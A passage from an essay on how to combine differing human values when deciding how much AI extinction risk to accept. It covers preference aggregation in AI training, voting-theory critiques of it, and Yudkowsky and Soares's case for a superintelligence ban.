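The proposal depends on people's values converging enough, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that they would. People with different moral views agree about most familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, but they may want completely different worlds once they turn their views into precise theories and have the power to act on them. A classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while someone who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer it empty. Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky fears this kind of divergence between humans and AIs, and asks what would prevent it among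 humans.

Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same place and each walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. People agree today on health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement might not last if everyone had plenty of both.

Given these doubts, reflection alone is unlikely to bring the 100 people to a single limit. Some might discover that they had overlooked their grandchildren and become more cautious, while others might see that they had underestimated how good a very long life could be and accept more risk. The doubts do not refute the proposal, since it includes a way to deal with disagreement that remains.

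The proposal also cannot settle how much AI risk to accept, because it needs a superintelligence that reliably does what its makers intend, and people must decide whether to build one before they can consult it.

### Training AI on conflicting preferences

Companies already combine many people's preferences when they train AI systems. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The AI then learns to produce answers that score well. Each answer gets a single score even when people disagree, so the method is a rule for aggregating preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

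Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method of learning from people's preferences in effect uses the Borda count when the data leave out what makes those preferences differ. The method can therefore have that voting rule's weaknesses, including that people can sway the result by answering strategically. Ge and colleagues found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that common versions of the method fail basic conditions from voting theory, and they designed alternatives that meet them.

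Conitzer and colleagues argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should decide deliberately whose feedback to collect, what form it should take and how to combine it. Anthropic's experiment with publicly chosen chatbot principles was an early attempt to do so.

Work on combining feedback can make AI systems fairer to people who disagree, partly because a chatbot can treat users differently. For example, it can give a religious user and an atheist different advice about a funeral. But a company cannot give each user a separate level of extinction risk, so it cannot decide whether to build the next system by improving how it combines feedback.

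### Whether to build, and for whom

Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to settle whether anyone should build superintelligence before discussing whose values it should serve. In *Aligned to whom?*, another online supplement to their book, they call the second question a trap for now, because people who ask it begin to think of superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it first, and may race for it. They think the winner would die with everyone else, since nobody can yet give an AI any particular goals. They compare superintelligence to "a suicide button" and want nations to agree on a ban without first agreeing about religion, justice or the good life.

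The 100-person example supports Yudkowsky and Soares if they are right about the danger. All 100 people refuse any risk above 40 percent and accept any risk below 2 percent, whichever rule or scale is used to combine their values. The choice of rule or scale matters only for risks in between. Yudkowsky and Soares think the actual risk is far above that range, so on their view the choice doesn't affect the answer.

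Many AI researchers put the risk inside the range, and for them the two questions are harder to separate. How much risk people will accept depends on what they expect to gain. If the 55 cautious people have low limits because they expect a few companies to keep the benefits, a binding promise to share them could raise those limits. The same promise would also weaken the incentive to race, because the winner would gain less. Yudkowsky and Soares's position allows for such a promise, since they recommend that any discussion of how to use superintelligence avoid winner-take-all proposals.

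Whether to stop AI can also depend on one's values. Forethought imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from terrorism but permanently make the future 5 percent worse through authoritarian rule. Someone who cares only about survival should support it, but someone who cares about how good the whole future is should oppose it, because a 99 percent chance of the better future is worth more than a guaranteed future that is only 95 percent as good. A government strong enough to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence might present the same choice.

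That is a reason to design a ban carefully, with limited powers and regular votes on whether to renew it, but a weak reason to wait for agreement on everything else. The 100 people can vote on whether to launch this year without a common scale of welfare or a theory of what they would want after a million years of reflection.
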